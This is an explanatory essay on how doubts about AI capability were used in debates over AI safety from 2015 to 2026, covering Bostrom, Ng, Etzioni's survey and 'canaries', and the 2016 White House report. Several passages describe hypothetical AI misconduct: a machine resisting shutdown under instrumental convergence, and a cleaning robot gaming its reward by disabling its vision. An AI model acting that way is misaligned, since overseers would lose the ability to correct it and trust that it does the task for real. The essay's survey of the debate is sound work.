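# How doubt about AI's abilities became an argument against AI safety work, 2015 to 2026

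## Two questions: what AI can do and whether it is dangerous

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as translating a sentence or planning a route. For most of the field's history, each program did one job. ChatGPT and its rivals do many because they use large language models, which are neural networks (webs of simple computing units whose connections change during training) that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. How capable such machines can become is a separate question from whether people would be safe if they became very capable. In public debate since about 2015, people have often answered both questions by saying that AI won't become very capable.

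Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Safety work is research and policy that aims to keep advanced AI under human control and prevent large-scale harm. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar definition, under which the damage must be irreversible (Bostrom 2009). By that standard, a pandemic that killed a billion people would not be an existential disaster if humanity later recovered. Two people arguing about whether AI is "dangerous" may mean different things, such as existential risk and fraud.

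AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score machines from 0% to 100% on tests adapted from those psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly because human cognition is itself not very general and partly because Hassabis leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

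People can start or stop doubting that AGI has arrived by switching definitions, without learning anything new about a machine. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems that researchers tested in 2025 failed the well-educated-adult standard. They had wide knowledge but very poor long-term memory, and the standard requires AI to match such an adult in every area. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said much the same of his company's new model. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

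### Bostrom's argument

Much of the later quarrel goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book of 2014 about what would follow if somebody built a machine that outclassed people at virtually everything. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and in Bostrom's view humanity would stand in the same position toward the machine. In the outline that Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, gave when he reviewed the book, the case runs roughly like this:

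1. AI is the most plausible route to superintelligence, since engineers can copy, edit and enlarge a program in ways they cannot copy, edit or enlarge a brain.
2. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Once the system does most of the improving itself, effort rises along with intelligence, and growth may turn explosive. One project could then pull far enough ahead to get its way across the whole world.
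3. Nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Nothing in logic prevents a machine as clever as Einstein from wanting only to count blades of grass. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better at it by staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
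5. So unless the designers choose the final goal with great care, catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, with no malice on the machine's part.

The argument that AI could be dangerous does not set a date. Bostrom wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. He thought human-level machines were somewhat likely to be built this century, but said that nobody could be sure. Brundage complained that newspaper articles of the time often missed this point when they tried to debunk the worry by listing what AI could not yet do.

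Better critics disputed the predicted explosive growth in AI's abilities. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" covers many separate mental skills, so no single improvement would raise them all, and one project would have no obvious way to outrun everyone else. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that computers might hit a wall of complexity after becoming as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. Someone who agrees with Bengio can expect AGI fairly soon and still doubt superintelligence.

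### Two kinds of doubt

Capability skepticism is the view that AI will not reach human-level general ability, or not for a long time, or not by present methods. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would happen "in the next couple of centuries", as quoted in the entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. Others think human-level AI may come sooner but that large language models are the wrong way to build it. Risk skepticism is the view that catastrophe from advanced AI is too unlikely or too speculative to deserve much effort now.

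Writers on the subject use the bare word "skeptic" for both. For Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a skeptic doubts the danger, or doubts that spending on safety is practical. For Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a skeptic doubts that AI will transform society in the first place, and they deliberately set aside whether the transformation would be good or bad. Yampolskiy's own catalogue of objections does keep the matters apart. It lists "Too Far" among objections about priorities and "Superintelligence is Impossible" among technical ones, with a separate entry for the claim that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic. (He is a party to the dispute, and compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, so his labels for opponents need some caution.)

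All four combinations of the two answers have well-known holders.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects AGI** | Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | Marc Andreessen, technology investor |
| **Doubts it is near, or that present methods lead there** | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Andrew Ng, machine-learning researcher, who likened the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars |

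Two of the placements are approximate. Andreessen is very confident in AI's power and scorns the people who fear it, but he discusses AI in general more than AGI by name. Marcus is worried about AI, though less clearly about extinction. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", but was troubled by how little control anyone had over the systems already in use. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he still held both that large language models would probably never deliver what developers had promised and that nobody could really align them, meaning make them reliably do what people intend.

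Holding both doubts does not settle what policy to adopt. In 2009 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers was skeptical of both an "intelligence explosion" and large-scale loss of control. According to the LessWrong entry, its members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable.

### Three inferences

"AGI is impossible, so AGI poses no risk" is valid reasoning, and if the premise is certain then so is the conclusion. Certainty is hard to come by, however. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why it matters, with the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth as their test case. A scientific argument gives the probability of a catastrophe, C, only on the condition S that the argument itself is sound. The probability that a decision-maker wants is

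$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(C \mid \text{not } S)$$

where the second term covers the cases in which the argument has a flaw. Take a report that puts a disaster at one in a billion. Give the report one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the disaster one chance in a thousand of happening if it is. The probability comes out at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

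A claim of impossibility sets the first term to zero and does not change the second. Suppose someone is 95% sure of a proof that AGI cannot exist, and thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving this century if the proof fails. That person should put the probability of AGI this century at 2.5%, which is low but far from impossible. A second, independent argument would lower the figure further, as Ord and colleagues note, so a skeptic with several unrelated arguments has a stronger case than one who relies on a single argument. Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong also lowers the estimates of people who are nearly certain of doom.

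The argument that no work is needed now because AGI is far off also requires a premise about how long preparation takes. If AGI is forty years away, people can wait thirty years to start on a safety problem that takes ten years to solve, but they must start now if it takes forty. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, made this case in 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to start immediately because they thought the solution would take several decades of research and coordination.

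Muehlhauser had little evidence for "several decades". He drew a comparison with climate change, and he allowed that the technical problem might look less daunting after more AI research. Toby Ord, a philosopher who also wanted more work on existential risk, discussed the same issue in a July 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He wrote that some research has to happen in sequence, like the floors of a skyscraper, but that the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. So both sides were guessing at the missing premise, though the people who said "not yet" seldom stated their guess.

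Even if present AI systems are weak, it does not follow that they are harmless. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, Marcus described "MAI risk", for mediocre AI: the risk from unreliable software that very many people use and that has access to everything else. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. His nearer-term examples were fraud, propaganda and help for terrorists, and he admitted that he had no idea how likely the worst outcomes were. His argument is enough to refute the claim that weak AI is harmless, but it falls well short of showing that weak AI is an existential risk. The weakness of present systems also does not show that future systems will be harmless, because those may not be weak.

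### The value of early work, in numbers

A rough formula helps to show where each doubt bites. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives in some period, *q* the chance of catastrophe if it does, and *r* the share of that risk which safety work done now would remove. The value of the work is *p* × *q* × *r*. With invented figures, and a catastrophe that kills all of roughly eight billion people:

| *p* | *q* | *r* | Risk removed | Expected lives saved |
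|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.05% | 4 million |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.005% | 400,000 |
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 40,000 |

Going from an even chance of AGI to one in twenty is a drastic change of mind, and it cuts the value of safety work tenfold, but the value falls to zero only if *p* = 0. A tenfold cut can still change whether the work is funded. If the work costs $1 billion, the cost per expected life saved rises from $250 to $2,500, and a funder who could save lives elsewhere for $1,000 each would pay in the first case and refuse in the second. Capability skepticism is therefore a good reason to spend less on safety, and sometimes to spend nothing, but only when combined with some view of *q*, *r* and the alternatives.

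Some people distrust any calculation that multiplies a small chance by eight billion lives. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by naming a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the AI case with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. In the table's 5% row, *p* × *q* is one in 200, a chance engineers would take seriously in a bridge. But this answer will only satisfy someone who accepts figures of roughly that size.

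### When nobody knows what the machine will look like

A skeptic who accepts the arithmetic so far should dispute *r*. In the table's last row, AGI has a 50% chance, but safety work is worth only a tenth of what it is worth to someone who puts AGI at 5%, because in that row the work hardly helps. The computer scientist Michael Littman has argued along these lines for years. He said in a 2015 interview that proposing specific safety mechanisms without understanding AGI is like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, quote the line and reply that AI already exists, so there is something to study, and that safety researchers have published a good deal.

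The first half of that reply is persuasive, but the second half does not answer Littman's complaint, which Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) reports in more detail. Littman thought that AGI would probably come eventually, after many more breakthroughs. He saw safety researchers as making deductions that were consistent with one another but that nobody was testing against the world, and he thought that if nobody can tell whether something is progress, it probably isn't. More papers of the same kind would not have changed his mind. He was glad to see research on how to specify what people want from a machine, because it would be useful immediately, but he did not count it as preparation for AGI.

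The two doubts connect here. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, it is less likely to come soon, which lowers *p*, and work on today's systems is less likely to carry over to it, which lowers *r*. For someone who doubts only the present methods, *r* falls even if they expect AGI soon. Ord, who argued for the other side, conceded much of this. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done decades ahead is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, since it may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or be far easier with later tools. He concluded that early work should continue but go mostly into building up money, influence and trained people and finding out which problems matter, where it could be worth ten times as much. He also wanted some early technical research, to learn whether the risk was credible. He presented both figures as guesses.

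Even with a modest *r*, AI safety work has to compete with other uses of the same people and money. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention from more immediate threats.

To find out how much Littman's view depended on his doubts about the technology, Kaufman asked what Littman would work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering and no new ideas. Littman found this hard to imagine, but guessed that even then he would not put loss of control among the most urgent problems. Eight years later, in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he said "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," a reason unrelated to timelines.

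## 2015 and 2016: "too far off to work on"

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of "not yet" came from Andrew Ng. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 a reporter asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out the human race. People usually quote one line of the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, but Ng made two arguments in it, and they need different answers.

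Ng saw no path by which the programs he and his colleagues wrote could "turn evil", and most of the people he talked to did not think the field was heading for sentience or consciousness. When the reporter asked whether forty more years of faster computers would change that, Ng replied that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms. His evidence was machine translation. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the text in the world that existed in both languages, far more than anybody could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

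He also said that he ignored evil AI for the same reason that he ignored overpopulation on Mars. He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years ("I don't know"), but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. He worried more about jobs, which he thought machines might take much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers.

The point about sentience doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, which never depended on a machine being conscious or spiteful. In a 2016 letter to the White House, excerpted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained that researchers instead feared advanced systems might pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what people had intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the same reasoning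 to the off switch in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that, by Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, a machine would resist being switched off even if it had no wish to live.

Ng's translation example is better, though it proves less than he thought. He was right that machines learned differently from people. Today's language models still take in far more text than anyone could read, and they translate between Chinese and English well anyway, so a machine did not have to learn as people do in order to catch up with them at this task. (Ng could fairly answer that the transformer, the network design behind those models, dates from 2017 and counts as a new idea.)

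Russell disagreed that the risk was too far off to work on. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defense, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He also thought Ng's comparison with Mars was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments put huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat when they got there.

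The asteroid comparison is a sufficient answer to anyone who objects only that AGI is far off, but a weaker answer to Ng's remark that he did not know how to work on the problem. Astronomers who found an asteroid would know its course, and engineers could start calculating at once. Ng thought that AGI would need algorithms nobody had yet. His view was therefore close to Michael Littman's, and his objection was really about *r*, the share of the risk that early work can remove. The Mars comparison is a somewhat better answer to him, since a designer who forgot the air would kill the passengers. But engineers would design the air supply together with the spacecraft, and probably not decades before anyone had a rocket. Russell's comparison therefore shows that safety should be part of building AI, but not that the work should start long in advance.

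### A counter-list of experts

Much of the press in 2015 contrasted worried celebrities with calm experts. *Popular Science* ran an article called "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". In May, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that these articles kept quoting the same few people, such as Ng and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. He responded by listing ten living researchers who were concerned about AI risk, along with two dead pioneers of computing, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

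Some of these people were hard to dismiss. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), had told a conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes, and that such machines "will not be under our control". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and added that many people would not accept that it had happened.

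Alexander chose the names on the list, so it shows that experts disagreed but not how many held each view. It also mixes the question of how capable AI would become with the question of whether it would be dangerous. Alexander included anyone eminent who had made strong statements about either extreme risk or a near-term singularity, meaning a runaway growth in machine intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec qualified because he predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050, but he welcomed the prospect and was no more worried than Ng.

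David McAllester, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, gave the best reason on the list for acting early without a forecast. He recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI would arrive between five and five hundred years from now. McAllester thought that with so much uncertainty it was prudent to consider safety already. Suppose someone takes McCarthy's range literally and asks for the chance that the wait, *T*, is at most forty years. If every year in the range is equally likely,

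$$P(T \le 40) = \frac{40 - 5}{500 - 5} \approx 7\%$$

If instead every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that a wait of 5 to 10 years has the same chance as one of 250 to 500,

$$P(T \le 40) = \frac{\ln(40/5)}{\ln(500/5)} \approx 45\%$$

Even the lower figure is much too high to ignore if the stakes are as large as McAllester feared. Ng qualified his "hundreds of years" with "I don't know," and someone who doesn't know should assign some probability to the early dates.

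Alexander then argued that the two camps were closer than the headlines suggested. The skeptics said human-level AI was nowhere near and banning AI research would be idiotic, and the leading worriers agreed on both counts. When pressed, LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it", though he thought there was plenty of time. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who was also often quoted in reassuring articles about AI, told an interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander concluded that the two camps differed about when to start preparing, and that this depended mostly on whether AI would pass human level slowly enough for people to deal with problems as they came up.

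This was a fair reading of LeCun and Horvitz but too charitable to the skeptics as a group. Ng had said plainly that he would not work on the problem, and the following year an expert panel and two professional societies used doubts about superintelligence to reassure the public and the government.

### Eighty Fellows and one question

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field. The AAAI, which names Fellows for long and significant contributions, sent them the anonymous survey on his behalf. It had one question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives in full. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them (41%) answered.

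| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on September 20, 2016. The headline read "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and the subtitle added that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat. (The magazine later softened the headline to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".)

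But Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about any threat. The last two rows add up to 92.5% who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated a danger that distant as no danger. Like Ng's remark, this depends on an unstated premise about how long preparation would take. The question was also too coarse to support his conclusion. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in the year 3000.

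Russell had ticked that box himself. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that Etzioni had counted Russell's answer as evidence that Russell was not worried. By the same reasoning, Bostrom would not count as worried either, since he thought the experts' dates were, if anything, too early.

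Dafoe and Russell then cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that did ask about danger. It went to several groups, including the hundred most cited researchers in AI. More than half of those who replied from that group gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also showed that the dates in the two surveys were consistent. Half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Anyone who agreed, and expected superintelligence to take some years more, would have had to choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey. Etzioni's results therefore did not contradict the earlier survey, and Dafoe and Russell remarked that his headline could just as well have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI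 is inevitable".

That alternative headline stretches the answers too, because someone who ticks a date has not called the event inevitable. The 15% figure also needs care. It combines outcomes that are merely bad with outcomes that end humanity, and only 29 of the hundred most cited researchers had replied. It is enough to refute the claim that experts see no threat, but it doesn't show that most of them expected a catastrophe. (Later surveys with thousands of respondents give firmer numbers.)

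Dafoe and Russell had two further replies. The stronger was a comparison with climate change. If people may ignore a catastrophe because most experts put it more than 25 years away, they may ignore much of global warming. The weaker was a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong in saying "never", but people tell it because it is extraordinary, and AI experts have also often predicted advances too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world's chess players within ten years, but it took forty.

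In a response printed below their article, Etzioni apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He repeated that people should judge claims about AI risk by data, and said his survey had supplied some. He did not address the objection that the data were about something else. But he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. On that scale, he and Bostrom hardly disagreed about dates.

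### "Probably even possible"

Etzioni also sat on the seventeen-member panel that wrote AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of a Stanford project that plans to review AI every five years for at least a century. The panel was asked to describe how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. In its summary, it kept to that period and found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. In the overview two pages later, the panel went much further and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

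Russell was astonished because, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. The panel gave no argument or evidence for the claim. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He blamed tribalism. In his view, researchers felt that outsiders were attacking AI, so they banded together and ended up defending their field by saying it would never reach its goal.

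Russell infers a lot from half a sentence. A "race of superhuman robots" might refer only to the android armies of the movies. If the panel meant more than that, some of its members disagreed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the panel, has written that "of course" human-level AI is possible in principle and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise, although he thinks it is very far away. In Etzioni's survey, 60 of the 80 Fellows had just estimated when superintelligence would arrive.

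The panel's reason for calming people down was that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hold up work on making AI safe and reliable. The panel offered no evidence for this political prediction, and fear had already led Musk to give $10 million for safety research in 2015. The press still repeated the reassurance. Digital Trends headlined its story *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us*.

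In 2016, the panel wrote that no general-purpose AI existed and that every application took years of specialized research. Large language models made this description outdated well before 2030.

### The White House asks for advice

The Obama administration was working out its AI policy during the same months and published its conclusions on October 12, 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The Council's technology committee wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines escaping human control "should have little impact on current policy".

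Doubts about AI's capabilities were part of the background. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years. The committee endorsed what it described as a consensus among private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. It stated this forecast more confidently than its own footnotes support. One footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away, and another cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

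The committee's main argument, however, did not depend on the forecast. The committee said that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It considered it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but not to make it the main driver of policy. In terms of the earlier formula, people do not have to agree on *p* or *q* if the same action is best whatever the values are.

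In 2016 this was close to true. MIRI was as worried as anyone, but its letter to the White House recommended against broad regulation. It asked for technical research and for developers to cooperate so that they would not race each other. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to interrupt a learning system without giving it a reason to resist and how to stop it from gaming its reward. The committee described reward gaming at some length, using an example from a recent paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. When the committee's report came out, MIRI called the recommendations on AGI reasonable and the result "very promising".

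The argument holds as long as people worried about AI are asking only for research and monitoring. Once somebody asks for a more burdensome measure, such as a limit on how powerful a system a company may train, the right answer depends on how likely and how near the danger is, and the committee had set those questions aside. The committee supported "long-term research", but its formal recommendation was for more basic research on AI in general, on top of the roughly $1.1 billion that the government had spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Most such research makes AI more capable, and so could bring AGI closer. The committee also recommended that AI researchers and safety professionals build up a mature field of AI safety engineering, and in several other recommendations it asked officials to watch for milestones toward AGI at home and abroad.

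White House officials wrote that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) instead compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better but played the subject down to avoid alarming the public.

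Before writing, the administration had asked for comments and received 161. In one of them, Stephen Smith wrote for the AAAI that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Yet he also called safety research urgent, proposed AI safety engineering as a discipline, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale at which machines make decisions, so that people could still oversee them. He argued that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. That is true of a trading program, but Bostrom denied that it was true of a superintelligence.

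Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, complained about "celebrity non-experts". He said superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized", and that exaggerated hopes and fears would both end in disappointment and a backlash against research. Researchers had reason to worry, because AI funding had collapsed before when the field failed to live up to its publicity. But the way to counter hype is to forecast accurately, and Bostrom could have agreed with Koenig that superintelligence was "decades away".

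Business groups and think tanks moved more directly from doubt to policy recommendations. The US Chamber of Commerce repeated Ng's point about sentience. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". In a submission published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the American Action Forum said that human-like AI "may never be achieved" and recommended a hands-off approach. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the government to dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI might eradicate the human race. Industry was not unanimous, though. Boeing's Manuel Beltran told the White House that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

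By the end of 2016, people were using the claim that advanced AI was far off to support different conclusions. Ng used it to justify working on other things, the AAAI used it to protect research funding while asking for more safety work, and the American Action Forum used it to oppose regulation. Others, including the researcher Kate Crawford in an op-ed that year, wanted attention to go to harms that AI was already causing.

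### Waiting for the canaries

President Obama made a sensible-sounding case for waiting in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off, but that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that showed it coming. He added that if people saw it approaching over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren could "figure it out". This is a better argument than Ng's because it includes a way to tell when to act, but it depends on signs that are easy to recognize and appear early enough.

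Etzioni proposed some in an article of early 2020 with the title "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's line-by-line reply on LessWrong, reprints the whole text. Etzioni did not count a computer's victory at Go or poker as a canary, since in his view people had done the real work by framing the problem. He named four that would count:

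- a program that formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager does who wants to drive, decides to practice parking and notices what went wrong
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- an AI doctor that can interview patients, weigh complications, consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected
- a machine that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni had tested Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, on the last of these. He told it that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa did not know. Etzioni found it hard to believe that AI was about to take over the world when it could not work out what "it" referred to. He wrote that until the canaries started dying, Ng's remark about Mars was "entirely correct", and that once one did, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must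 never do.

Etzioni deserves credit for saying what would change his mind, which few skeptics had done. But he was looking for signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", and such a sign cannot also guarantee "ample time". The critic on LessWrong agreed that all four would be real signs but replied that they would come too late for a difficult job that might take many years. Writing in early 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading, the critic compared Etzioni's plan to giving the Centers for Disease Control no money for pandemics until a local outbreak was under way. A commenter pointed out that AI was already making progress on the conversation sign. Sentences like the one about the trophy make up a standard test, the Winograd schemas. On that test, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had raised the best score by a language model from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for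 people.

*Artificial Canaries* later offered a prototype of a more systematic way to choose such signs. Etzioni had relied on his own judgment to choose his four, and some have appeared before others.

Conversation was the first of the article's warning signs to appear. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after the article, and people now discuss whatever they like with it and its rivals, none of which would have trouble with the question about the trophy.

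AI can now do most of what a human driver does. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. According to Waymo's own crash figures, its cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where it operates. However, human drivers can also drive in areas that Waymo has not prepared for.

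The AI doctor is harder to judge. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that a language model made more accurate diagnoses than primary care doctors when actors played the patients and typed their answers. The study tested interviewing and diagnosis, but Etzioni asked for a doctor's whole range of work. Law and liability also limit what software may do without a doctor, so a machine could be able to do the work some time before anyone saw it in practice.

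Etzioni thought the self-directed learner was far off. AI agents now propose machine-learning experiments, write the code, run them and use the results to decide what to try next. People usually still choose the overall aim, and nothing in these systems corresponds to the teenager's wish to be independent of her parents. Judged by what the machine can do, this warning sign has probably appeared, though someone who thinks the wish is essential can say it hasn't.

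By Etzioni's own test, Ng's remark stopped being "entirely correct" around the end of 2022. The "ample time" for designing off-switches lasted less than four years if Jensen Huang was right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but some of it remains if he was wrong.

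## 2016 to 2022: the argument that existential risk is a distraction

Ng and Etzioni thought the danger from AI was too distant to matter yet. The present-harms critics thought that talking about it was already doing damage, and they put discrimination, labor exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power ahead of existential risk. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research, made their case in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times on June 25, 2016. She wrote that warnings from people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from what AI was already doing to people at work, at home and in the courts.

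Her examples in the New York Times op-ed included a Google photo app that had labeled pictures of black people as gorillas, Nikon camera software that read Asian faces as blinking, and a program that judges used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. She blamed the first two on data, since a program that learns from photos of mostly white people will have trouble with everyone else. In lines that Boing Boing quoted that summer, she wrote that the loudest voices worrying about AI were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

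That last point may explain why some dangers get more attention than others. It does not show that the threat of an AI "apex predator" is unreal, and Crawford's argument did not depend on that claim.

In October she and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expanded the argument in *Nature*, in the same week that the White House published its report on AI, which followed workshops they had helped to organize. Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI, although nobody had agreed on how to measure its effects on people over time. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought the real problem was that computers are "too stupid and they've already taken over the world", and that people were wrong to worry about them becoming too clever.

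Crawford and Calo worried about the weakness of AI, which Ng had treated as a reason to relax. They complained that many researchers who thought the field was too young to produce runaway machine intelligence were still happy to see relatively untested systems used in hospitals and courtrooms.

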